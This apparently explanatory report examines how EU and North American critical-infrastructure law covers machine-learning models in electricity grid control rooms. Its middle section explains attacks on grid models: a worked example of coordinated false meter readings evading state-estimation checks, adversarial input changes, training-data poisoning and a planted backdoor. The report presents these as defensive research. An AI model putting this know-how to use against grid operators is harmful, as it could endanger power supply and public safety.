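# How critical infrastructure security law handles machine learning in electricity grid operations

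## What do learned models do in grid operations, and which laws reach them?

Machine learning in grid operation means using models fitted to data, instead of rules written by engineers, to forecast, monitor and sometimes steer an electricity network. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Department of Energy, reports that researchers had tried neural networks on load forecasting, the prediction of electricity demand, by 1990. Grid operators have since moved such models into their control rooms or next to them. Control rooms are also subject to critical infrastructure law, which places security duties on companies whose failure would endanger a whole society. The four sets of rules that matter most are the EU's AI Act, the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity with its companion code for electricity,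 the German law on critical infrastructure (KRITIS), and the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Only the AI Act was written with learned models in mind.

### How a control room keeps a grid stable

Grids store very little energy, so power plants must produce electricity at the moment customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current, set at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, rises if they produce too much and falls if they produce too little. Spinning turbines resist the change at first, governors on the generators correct it within a fraction of a second, and the control centre then adjusts the output of individual plants.

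Frequency is common to the whole network, but voltage is local. It depends on reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines without doing useful work. Too little reactive power can make the voltage collapse, and too much can raise it beyond what the insulation withstands and cause arcs, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff's *Reliability Primer* (2024). Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after voltages rose fast and generators disconnected one after another. The expert panel's final report, published in March by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage and reactive power control. It does not list a learned model among the causes.

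The control room sees the grid through meters in the substations, which send in voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers. Some readings arrive late, some are wrong and some never arrive. A calculation known as state estimation turns them into one consistent picture by looking for the set of voltages x that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is the value calculated from physics for that meter if the voltages were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that monitors and steers a transmission grid, finds the best fit and sets aside readings far from it, which probably come from broken meters.

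Most of what operators do next follows from the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Operators therefore always keep a margin for the worst failure that could come next. After a failure, they have at most 30 minutes, according to FERC, to bring the system back within its limits and make it able to withstand another. In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each transmission system operator (TSO), the company that runs a high-voltage network, to simulate such losses at least every 15 minutes. If a simulated loss would push a voltage or a flow out of bounds, the TSO takes a remedial action from the regulation's list. The options include switching capacitors, rearranging the connections inside a substation, changing the output of power plants, and moving a transformer's tap changer,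 a switch that alters the ratio between the transformer's two voltages in small steps.

Grid operation already depends heavily on software, and the same regulation reflects this. If the state estimation software or the means of controlling tap changers is unavailable for longer than 30 minutes, the grid counts as being in an emergency state even when every voltage is in range. A program that keeps running but produces wrong answers does not trigger this rule, although the TSO must also ensure that such tools are reliable.

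### Where learned models now sit

Forecasting is the most established use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's load, describes its models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how full the grid's batteries will be, and another predicts how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and also a day and a week ahead. The main forecast is a plain average of seven models, most of them built from decision trees, and a neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather. Staff view the results on an internal web page. The forecasts affect the grid only when a person, or another program that takes them as input, acts on them.

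Anomaly detection is less mature, at least in Texas. ERCOT is developing a learned tool to find errors in the input data of its real-time market, because its current hand-written rules can miss an error for more than six months. The tool monitors prices, so a mistake would cost money long before it affected grid stability. If the same technique were applied to grid measurements, a mistake could affect stability sooner.

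Security assessment checks whether the grid would survive a failure, and learned models are attractive for it because they are fast. ERCOT limits the scope of its real-time studies because the full calculation is so heavy, and it lists a learned shortcut only as a possibility. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), from a working group of the engineering association IEEE, similarly lists learned early warning of voltage instability as an emerging application, with trials on standard test networks of 14 and 118 nodes. It lists a neural network in line protection as an existing application. When a fault hits one of a line's three phases, the relay briefly disconnects that phase, but the other two may keep feeding an arc, and reconnecting too soon then fails. The neural network detects whether the arc has gone out. Learned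 components are therefore already used close to the switchgear when their task is narrow enough.

The Dutch TSO, TenneT, has a tool that recommends how to rearrange substations to relieve overloaded lines. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, the first version covers nine substations, runs for about an hour the evening before the day it plans for, and gives the operator 20 to 30 strategies to choose from. The paper classes the tool as artificial intelligence, but this version contains no trained model. It computes the power flows for every arrangement in scope and searches the results. The Delft thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* lists GridOptions among the first AI-based support tools in TSO control rooms, all of which are still limited to giving context and recommendations.

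Learned alternatives exist for the same task, mostly trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a simulator. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a series of competitions that the French operator RTE and its partners set up for these programs. NESO, the system operator of Great Britain, found switching tools of some kind partly developed and operational at 13 TSOs, but judged the technology to be at an early stage.

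Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, has gone furthest in handing a decision over to software. Its Optimizer Autopilot manages control energy, the extra production or consumption that a TSO calls on at short notice to hold the frequency. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* reports that it began as a recommendation tool that operators used so little that Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. Between January and May 2025 a joint team put an automated version into service. It calculates how much control energy the grid needs, then selects and activates the cheapest bids automatically, while operators regularly check the results. Steiner, who writes for Swissgrid's communications department, gives no error rates and does not explain how much of the tool is fitted to data.

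American operators sound more cautious. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses an AI tool called HyperQ for office work, reviewing the paperwork of power plants that want to connect. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". ERCOT sees a future for language-model assistants that suggest actions in an emergency, but has not reported any in service.

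### What sets a learned component apart

An automatic tap controller follows a rule such as "if the voltage stays below 98 per cent of its nominal value for 60 seconds, move up one step". An inspector can read the rule, judge whether 98 and 60 are sensible, and test values on either side of them. A learned component has no such rule to read. Chen and colleagues describe machine learning as building its model from data instead of from scientific equations. A deep neural network can hold millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and these determine its behaviour, since the program code only multiplies and adds.

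A regulator has no specification, in the usual sense, for a learned grid model. The developer can specify the task, such as warning ten minutes before a voltage leaves its range and missing fewer than one case in a thousand. But the developer can't supply the right answer for every input, since the reason for using learning was to avoid that work. Grid models are easier to check than most because the physics is known, so a tester can compare the model with a full simulation case by case. But the comparison covers only the cases somebody thought to simulate, and a person tampering with the measurements would choose others.

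The grid also changes, so a model's training data stops matching it. ERCOT expects that it will have to tune its models continuously because the network evolves, sometimes very fast. In the part of the Netherlands that GridOptions covers, cheap land attracted solar parks, and operators now face new flow patterns. An engineer can reread a hand-written rule and notice that it is out of date, but nobody notices a learned component becoming less accurate unless they measure it.

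Retraining a model to correct it replaces its weights, which can change its output for a given input even if the code, server and network connections stay the same. The retrained model may perform better on average but worse at a critical time. Whether the law covers this change depends on what it requires the operator to track. Under a rule that requires tracking installed software, retraining may not count as a change.

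Records could make up for some of this, if utilities kept them. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of interpreting it, and is hopeful about methods that credit each input with a share of the prediction. These methods help an engineer understand an output after the event but guarantee nothing about the next one.

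### A voltage model in three versions

To compare the laws, we can apply them to one hypothetical model with three degrees of authority. A TSO runs a neural network on a server in its control centre, connected to the EMS. Every minute the model takes in the state estimate (voltages, flows, tap and breaker positions) and the forecasts for demand, wind and sun. It predicts the highest and lowest voltage at each substation over the next 15 minutes, for the grid as it stands and for the loss of any single element. A vendor trained the model on archived operating data and simulated outages, and sells it under its own name. The TSO retrains it on recent data every three months without changing the code. The TSO still runs the full simulation every 15 minutes and uses the model in between. The protection relays stay in place and do not depend on the model.

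| Version | What the model produces | Who moves the tap changer | First effect of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, warns | An alarm on the operator's screen | The operator, after working out a response | The operator misses a problem or chases a false one |
| B, recommends | An alarm and a proposal, such as two steps down on a named transformer | The operator, by accepting the proposal | The operator approves a harmful step |
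| C, acts | A command to the tap changer, within a range the TSO has set | The model; the operator watches and can switch it off | The tap changer moves before anyone has looked |

In a grid that is already short of reactive power, a wrong step by a tap changer can hasten a voltage collapse. A tap changer creates no reactive power, so holding up the voltage on the customers' side draws more of it from the high-voltage side. Regulation 2017/1485 therefore lets a TSO order distribution companies to block the automatic voltage control of their transformers when a collapse threatens.

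Versions A and B resemble trials and tools already described. Version C has no close match for voltage. The most similar tool is Swissgrid's autopilot, though it handles balancing and Switzerland is outside the EU. It is still relevant because it went from recommending actions to taking them within a few months. The difference between B and C may also be small in daily work, since an operator with many alarms and little time can start accepting every proposal.

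### Three legal approaches

Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* describes the Act as product-safety legislation. Its duties depend on a system's intended use and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The deployer that uses the system, here the TSO, has fewer duties. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which correspond almost exactly to versions A, B and C respectively. Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The heavy requirements apply to high-risk systems, which in electricity means those intended as safety components in running the infrastructure. In draft guidelines, the European Commission counts as high-risk a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on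 grid stability, but it leaves out many tools that merely support decisions, so it is debatable whether versions A and B are high-risk. The Commission should finish the guidelines by the end of 2026. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

NIS2 and the German KRITIS rules regulate companies. They cover a TSO because of the service it provides, and require it to manage the security risks of the network and information systems it depends on, report serious incidents and answer to a supervisory authority. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state writes it into national law. The EU's cybersecurity code for electricity adds procedures for companies that matter to cross-border flows. These duties don't mention machine learning, but they cover all three versions of the voltage model because it is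 an information system in the control centre. They are broad and therefore vague. A duty to take appropriate measures leaves the operator, and later the supervisor, to decide whether those include testing the model against falsified data.

The North American approach starts from a list of assets. In 2005 Congress let FERC certify a private body to develop and enforce mandatory reliability standards. FERC certified NERC, and it reviews and approves NERC's standards but does not write them. The standards bind users, owners and operators of the bulk power system but do not cover local distribution. Under the CIP standards, a company on NERC's register identifies its BES Cyber Systems and applies prescribed controls to them according to their impact. These systems are groups of devices whose failure or misuse would harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. Version C is a much more obvious candidate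 for the list than version A. The controls already affect learned models indirectly. ERCOT reports that complying with CIP limits its use of cloud computing, which other industries often use for machine learning. It also reports that buying supercomputers for its own site raises concerns about cost and access.

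## How can a learned grid model be made to fail?

A learned grid model can fail for four reasons, three of which involve an attacker. The grid can move into conditions that the training data did not cover. An attacker can slightly alter an input to make the model err, creating an adversarial example. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning, or falsify measurements before they reach the state estimation, so that the model works correctly but on a false estimate of the grid's state. Good network security makes all three kinds of tampering harder but does not help with unfamiliar conditions.

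### Unfamiliar conditions

The TSO's archive holds few cases in which the grid lost an element, so the vendor also trained the voltage model on simulated outages. Results in *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for learned models that calculate power flows, support that choice. Models trained only on the intact grid generally did poorly when one or two elements were missing, and training on cases with one missing element improved the results in both situations. Still, none of the models balanced the power flows as closely as Newton-Raphson, the standard iterative calculation.

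Moving a model to another grid is harder still. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of neural network on small grids and tested them on a larger one with 500 buses (a bus is a node where lines, generators or loads connect) in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*. Building the physical equations into the training objective helped, and varying the line data during training improved transfer by up to 54.6 per cent. Randomly removing lines and generators did not help consistently. Training on several small grids did no better than training on the best single one, and the transferred models still performed worse than models trained on the large grid itself. A vendor that wants to sell one voltage model to several TSOs will therefore probably need data from each of them.

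### False measurements that pass the grid's own check

State estimation already has a defence against broken meters, since it sets aside readings that fit badly with the rest. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this defence fails against someone who knows the grid's configuration. They used a linear approximation of the grid equations called the DC model:

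z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x the unknown state, e the meter errors, and H a matrix determined by the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The software calculates the best estimate of the state, x̂, and then the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ implies. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the software treats some readings as bad.

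Now suppose an attacker adds an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c is any list of numbers. The best estimate is a linear function of the readings, so it moves by exactly c, from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as the old one. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

Suppose a grid has one unknown state x and three equally accurate meters, with readings z₁, z₂ and z₃. The first two meters measure the same line and should each read x. The third measures a parallel line that carries twice as much power, so it should read 2x. The best estimate of x is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃) / 6. The alarm threshold is 6.

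| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 102, 98, 200 | 100 | 2, −2, 0 | 2.8 |
| Attacker adds 30 to the first meter only | 132, 98, 200 | 105 | 27, −7, −10 | 29.6 |
| Attacker adds 30, 30 and 60 | 132, 128, 260 | 130 | 2, −2, 0 | 2.8 |

An attacker can shift the estimate without setting off the alarm by changing the readings together so that they describe a different, physically possible state of the grid. This works because the check tests only whether the readings are consistent with one another. An uncoordinated attack shifts the estimate by 5 and sets off the alarm, while a coordinated one shifts it by 30 and goes undetected.

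Liu and colleagues tested such attacks on simulated grids of 9 to 300 buses. On the largest, which has 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable.

This failure is hard to fix in the voltage model because the model itself has no flaw. It predicts accurately from the state estimate it receives, but that estimate is false. Comparing its predictions with the TSO's full simulation would not expose the falsification, because the simulation starts from the same estimate. Conventional software is just as exposed to this failure as a learned component.

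The proof does not carry over directly to the voltage model, because the DC model largely ignores voltage magnitudes and reactive power, which the voltage model deals with. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, extended the attack to the nonlinear equations that include both and traced how it could lead to physical damage. The attacker makes demand appear to shift between places, and the software that schedules the power plants responds with instructions that overload a line. Moderate shifts were enough if the attacker picked the right part of the network.

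### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example exploits the model itself through small changes to its inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of 100 inputs by 0.05, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 0.5. The total is now 0.55, so the alarm should sound. An attacker lowers every input by 0.02, a change too small for anyone to notice on a single meter. Each change lowers the total by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so together they lower it by 0.1, to 0.45, and the alarm stays off.

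An attacker who pushes every input in the harmful direction can shift a linear model's score about ten times as far as random errors of the same size, which mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker lowers inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. A deep neural network isn't linear, but it behaves approximately linearly for small changes, so the attacker can replace the weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly each input affects the output.

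In *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, Song, Tan and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and deliberately chosen changes on a neural network that judges whether voltages will recover after a fault. Given one second of voltage readings (3,900 numbers) from the 39 buses of a simulated grid, the network was right in 99.5 per cent of cases. Random noise of up to 0.2 times the nominal voltage reduced its accuracy to 99.3 per cent, while deliberately chosen changes within the same limit reduced it to 45.4 per cent.

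The same arithmetic shows why physical limits reduce the threat. If the attacker can reach only 10 of the 100 inputs, the score moves by 0.01, and the attacker would have to change each input by 0.2 to get the original effect. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested an attack method that looks for the smallest sufficient change. An attacker who controlled 25 buses or fewer had to alter their voltages by an average of between 0.27 and 2.12 times the nominal value. Operators would almost certainly notice a substation that appeared to run at three times its normal voltage. With 30 buses or more, a change of 0.16 times the nominal value was enough.

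The laws of physics limit the attacker's choices further. Unlike pixels in a photograph, which can each take any value, grid readings must be consistent with each other or the residual check will catch them. In the three-meter example, the attacker can alter three readings but can choose only one number freely, c. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), methods taken directly from image recognition are therefore not effective against learned detectors of false grid data. Researchers have adapted one of these methods so that the altered data get past both the detector and the residual check. But the data must still mislead the state estimate as the attacker intended, and changes that make them harder to detect can weaken that effect.

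Attackers must keep their changes small to avoid detection, even in data that obey no physical law. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines attacks on the electricity price forecasts that factories use to schedule their consumption. Larger changes caused larger forecast errors but were easier to detect, and the study puts the limit for a hidden attack at a tenth of the largest size tested.

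### What the experiments found

Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, gave an early demonstration that small changes to a model's inputs can make it fail. They trained a neural network to sort voltage signals into normal ones and three kinds of disturbance, and it classified 97.5 per cent of the test signals correctly. Then they trained a substitute network, worked out which changes would mislead it, and applied those changes to the original network's inputs. Small changes to 40 per cent of the entries in each signal cut the original network's accuracy to 67.5 per cent. They also attacked a network that forecast the energy use of a simulated office building in Seattle. Shifting the temperature settings by an average of 0.35 per cent and the occupancy figures by 2.44 per cent raised the forecast error from 5.29 to 25.90 per cent.

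The classifier was tested on only 200 signals, and neither task is one that control rooms perform, so these figures are a poor guide to how a TSO's model would fare. The method is more relevant, because keeping a model secret offers little protection if an attacker can train a similar one. Song and colleagues later confirmed this for stability assessment, where four of their six attack methods still worked when developed on a substitute model.

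Later studies moved closer to grid operation. *QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also assessed voltage stability on a simulated 39-bus grid, using a neural network that includes a simulated quantum circuit. The network was about 99.9 per cent accurate before any tampering. As the tampering increased, two of the three attack methods eventually made it misclassify systematically, and the third cut its accuracy to around 20 per cent when the attacker had only partial knowledge. After adversarial training, in which developers add attacked inputs with the correct answers to the training data, accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent against the same three methods. The 99.9 per cent figure depended heavily on how the team prepared its data. A second network generated about 8,000 of the 10,000 cases, and without these cases and an automatic labelling step, accuracy was only 63.89 per cent.

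Forecasting provides the clearest example of how an attack on a model can cause damage beyond it. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) examines the hours after a blackout, when an operator reconnects customers in stages according to forecast demand. The researchers altered a few entries in the weather data used to forecast demand at seven buses on a simulated 123-bus network, which was split into four microgrids. In the worst-hit microgrid, altering four entries made the restoration plan fail at the second stage and left 81 per cent of the load without power. In two others, the plan failed at the third stage after six and eight entries were altered, though in one of these only 1.2 per cent of the load stayed off. The fourth recovered normally, probably because it had enough spare generating capacity.

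The worst failure came from a forecast error of less than 1 per cent. The plan was based on a load of 2,822 kilowatts, but the real load was 2,844, and the microgrid's inverters could not increase their output fast enough to cover the difference. Chao and colleagues assumed that forecasts are accurate when nobody attacks them. Real forecasts for small areas often miss by more than 1 per cent, so a plan with so little reserve could fail without any attacker.

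Learned controllers are the nearest match for version C. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one to set tap changers, capacitors, batteries and solar inverters on a simulated 123-bus distribution network. Over 50 simulated days, buses left the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal voltage 650 times without an attack and 5,437 times when voltage readings were altered. A controller trained against the same attack method had no violations, while one trained against a weaker method still had 257.

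These effects are large, but the test conditions favored the attacker. The attack could shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 times nominal, the full width of the permitted range. The altered readings also did not have to satisfy the grid equations or pass a residual check, so a real state estimator might have rejected many of them.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a program that relieves overloaded lines by rearranging substations, the same kind of task that TenneT's tool supports. They ran it on a simulated 14-bus grid. Under random measurement faults, the grid ran for more than 90 per cent of its normal time in most settings, though the program took many more actions to keep it running. An attacker that altered the readings slightly at every step did little harm. An attacker that had learned by trial and error when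 and where to attack cut all three performance measures, including how long the grid kept running, to below 30 per cent of normal. This attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which an ordinary plausibility check should catch. The published results do not separate the effect of these replacements from that of subtler changes, so an attack that avoids detection may do less harm.

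### Tampering with the training data

Poisoning corrupts a model's training data before anyone uses the model, and its simplest form works even on models that are not neural networks. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) considers a load forecast based on ordinary linear regression and an attacker who raises a random share of the recorded loads by a fixed percentage. The model fitted to these records overestimates demand, and the operator pays for power that nobody needs.

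More elaborate poisoning attacks target particular decisions. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, 2025) compares how three types of learned model withstand poisoning when they replace the calculation that finds the cheapest workable output for each power plant. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes a backdoor for models that forecast conditions on distribution grids. The attacker plants training examples that pair a hidden pattern with false answers. The trained model forecasts normally until the pattern appears in its inputs, then makes an error designed to disrupt grid operation as much as possible. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the live inputs.

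In the running example, falsified measurements that pass the residual check also enter the TSO's archive and become training data at the next quarterly retraining. A single break-in could thus affect the model long after the TSO has closed the security gap, unless it also finds and removes the false records.

### Would a real attacker bother?

All the experiments on altered inputs ran in simulation, and they gave the attacker very different starting positions.

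| Study | Knowledge of the model | What the attacker could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tan and Deka | None, but data to train a substitute | 10 per cent of the forecast's inputs, up to 40 per cent of the signal's |
| Song and colleagues | Full in some tests, a substitute in others | Voltages at 1 to 39 buses |
| Li and colleagues | Full in some tests, partial in others | Voltage readings |
| Chao and colleagues | Full in one version, only the ability to query the model in the other | Weather data |
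| Chung and Zhang | Full | All voltage readings |
| Tjhay and colleagues | Only the ability to query the model | Generation, load and line flow readings |

An attacker would probably find it easier to learn about the model than to gain access to live data. Song and colleagues argue that a patient attacker could get the training data or the model by deceiving employees. Their rule of thumb was that a successful attack required tampering with about half the buses, and most methods also required reading the true voltages, calculating the changes and delivering them in time. They consider these attacks less credible than ones that use a single prepared pattern, which works on most inputs and doesn't require reading the voltages. With about half the buses under attack, such patterns cut the stability model's accuracy to between 50 and 63 per cent, which is close to useless for a yes-or-no question.

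They rate the prepared patterns as credible as false data injection, but that attack is itself hard to carry out. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) list the obstacles to their own attack in the longer journal version of their work. The attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes often because of maintenance and outages and is normally available only in control centres. Most of the meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

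The main objection is that anyone with so much access has easier ways to cause harm. Song and colleagues themselves note that an intruder in the control centre's network could change the result of the stability assessment directly. The objection is stronger for version C, since someone who can rewrite the model's inputs on its server may also be able to send commands to the tap changer. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 opened circuit breakers through the electricity companies' own control systems.

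The objection is weaker for attackers who can change data but cannot send commands. Weather data often come from outside suppliers over external networks and, according to Chao and colleagues, lack rigorous cryptographic protection. Forecast suppliers are targets too. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load-forecasting provider, though it does not report that anyone falsified a forecast. An attacker can also tamper with the communication links from substations, or disturb the sensors with electromagnetic interference, which takes considerable skill but no access to the control centre. A wrong prediction is also easier to mistake for an accident than an unauthorised command is, especially if the utility can't reconstruct its model's inputs.

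How much this matters depends on where a model gets its inputs. The voltage model takes its demand, wind and solar forecasts partly from outside data, but the state estimate comes from the TSO's own meters and probably affects the model's output more when it looks only 15 minutes ahead. A tool that plans substation switching a day ahead depends much more on forecasts, so an outsider could influence it more easily, though its operators have all night to check the plan.

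## When does the EU AI Act treat a grid model as high-risk?

The EU AI Act's rules on resistance to tampering apply only to high-risk systems, so a TSO that wants to buy a voltage model first needs to know whether the model is high-risk. The answer depends on four texts that do not always agree: an annex entry, a definition that the EU rewrote in July 2026, an explanatory recital from 2024, and non-binding draft guidelines.

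### What counts as a safety component

The Act makes AI systems high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products, such as lifts and medical devices, that other EU laws already require an outside body to assess. Control-room software is not normally such a product. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI systems intended as safety components in running the electricity supply, as well as water, gas and heating supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure.

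Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a model is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that it is there to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The original definition included both tests but did not explain what a safety function was, and legislators worried that the category would become too broad. Legislators also made clear that the provider determines a component's purpose.

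The two tests can give different results for software with an economic purpose. For example, a program that adjusts transformers to reduce energy losses is meant to save money, so it has no safety function. But a malfunction that raised the voltage too far could destroy equipment, so the program may qualify as high-risk under the second test, which considers the consequences of a malfunction. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this test covers systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

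Two new paragraphs in Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), change which systems count as high-risk. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, automation, efficiency or performance. Article 6(1b) puts back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety but, unlike the definition of a safety component, does not mention property. A loss-reduction program that could wreck a transformer without hurting anyone might therefore not be high-risk. Such a program is arguably related to safety, however, in which case Article 6(1a) would not exclude it. No court has ruled on this.

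Recital 55 adds a description of safety components specific to infrastructure. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its aims. They guide the reading of the articles but cannot override them. The recital says that safety components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, quotes the passage in its guide *Risk levels of AI systems*. The recital's examples are water pressure monitors and the controllers of fire alarms in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components meant only for cybersecurity. The phrase about necessity probably comes from the negotiations, when, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*, members of the European Parliament wanted to separate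 the systems that manage infrastructure from its safety components.

### The user must be a critical entity

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, 12 days after negotiators had agreed on the amendment. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the draft still appeared to be the latest version in early December. Its general chapter acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

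The draft adds that an AI system is a safety component in critical infrastructure only if its user is a critical entity, meaning that a member state has identified it as one under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, the EU law on keeping essential services running. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, quotes the passage in its commentary *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026). According to the Florence School of Regulation, electricity network operators, producers, suppliers and market operators can all be critical entities, but only if their government has named them. Germany names them under its KRITIS law.

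The same voltage model could thus be high-risk at a TSO and unregulated at a neighbouring distribution company. The directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. A national TSO is an obvious candidate, so the condition probably matters more for smaller network companies.

The vendor has to classify its product, but the classification depends on a fact about the customer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that customers need not disclose this fact. Their procurement documents may instead require compliance with the high-risk rules. A vendor that sells to many network companies may find it simplest to treat the model as high-risk for all of them.

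The legal basis for the condition is weak. The AI Act uses the CER Directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)829* reproduces. The definition covers any asset, facility, network or system necessary for providing an essential service, with no mention of whether a government has named the owner. RTR agrees with the Commission's reading of the Act because critical infrastructure generally belongs to a critical entity. Modulos doubts that the condition follows from the Act and warns that national authorities and courts could ignore it. If they did, a vendor that had relied on the condition would have sold a high-risk system without meeting the requirements.

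### Exceptions that rarely help

Article 6(3) can exempt a system on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, spots departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares for someone else's assessment. Version A might seem to meet the last condition, because the operator still has to work out a response.

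McCann FitzGerald expects these exceptions to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the grid does more than a supporting task. Version B has a further problem because it gives specific recommendations, such as "two steps down on this transformer". Under the draft, as the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises it, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory.

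A provider that uses an exception must document its reasoning and register the system, but a provider that decides its model was never a safety component has to do neither. Modulos points out that this gives providers a reason to make the second, bolder claim, since it leaves no record for an authority to check. The Commission's examples also make that claim the easier of the two to make for grid models.

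### The Commission's electricity examples

The Commission's help desk for the Act lists examples from the draft on a page called *Critical Infrastructure*. These are the main ones for electricity:

| System | High-risk? | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control guarding a site | Yes | Protects the infrastructure directly |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
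| Anomaly detection whose results feed later improvements or go to an operator for checking | No | Only enriches decision-making |
| Outage warnings sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, and cannot act by itself |
| Demand forecasting | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting of grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
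| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | Serves only cybersecurity |

The two anomaly detectors use nearly the same technique on nearly the same data. One difference is timing, since a tool that analyses last month's measurements to improve next year's procedures is further from danger than one that informs a decision about a shutdown now. But the Commission also describes the detector it excludes from the high-risk class as finding anomalies during grid operation for a human operator to check, and the included detector also supports human decisions. A vendor could therefore describe one product either way. In its general chapter, the Commission tries to prevent this by looking at the provider's manuals, sales material and overall presentation, so that a disclaimer alone does not keep a system out of the class. That helps against vendors who advertise a use and disclaim it in the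 small print, but it does not help much when both descriptions are true.

The most surprising exclusion is the imbalance forecast. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and market participants, affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecast because the link to harm is not direct. A reasonable argument for this is that almost every forecast in the sector affects stability a little, and operators hold reserves because they expect forecasts to be wrong. If indirect effects were enough, weather forecasts might be high-risk too.

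However, reserves are sized for ordinary forecast errors, and a deliberately altered forecast could be off by more. The draft exempts forecasting tools from the Act's requirements on tampering, but these tools rely on outside data, which may make them the easiest target for an attacker who cannot get into the control centre.

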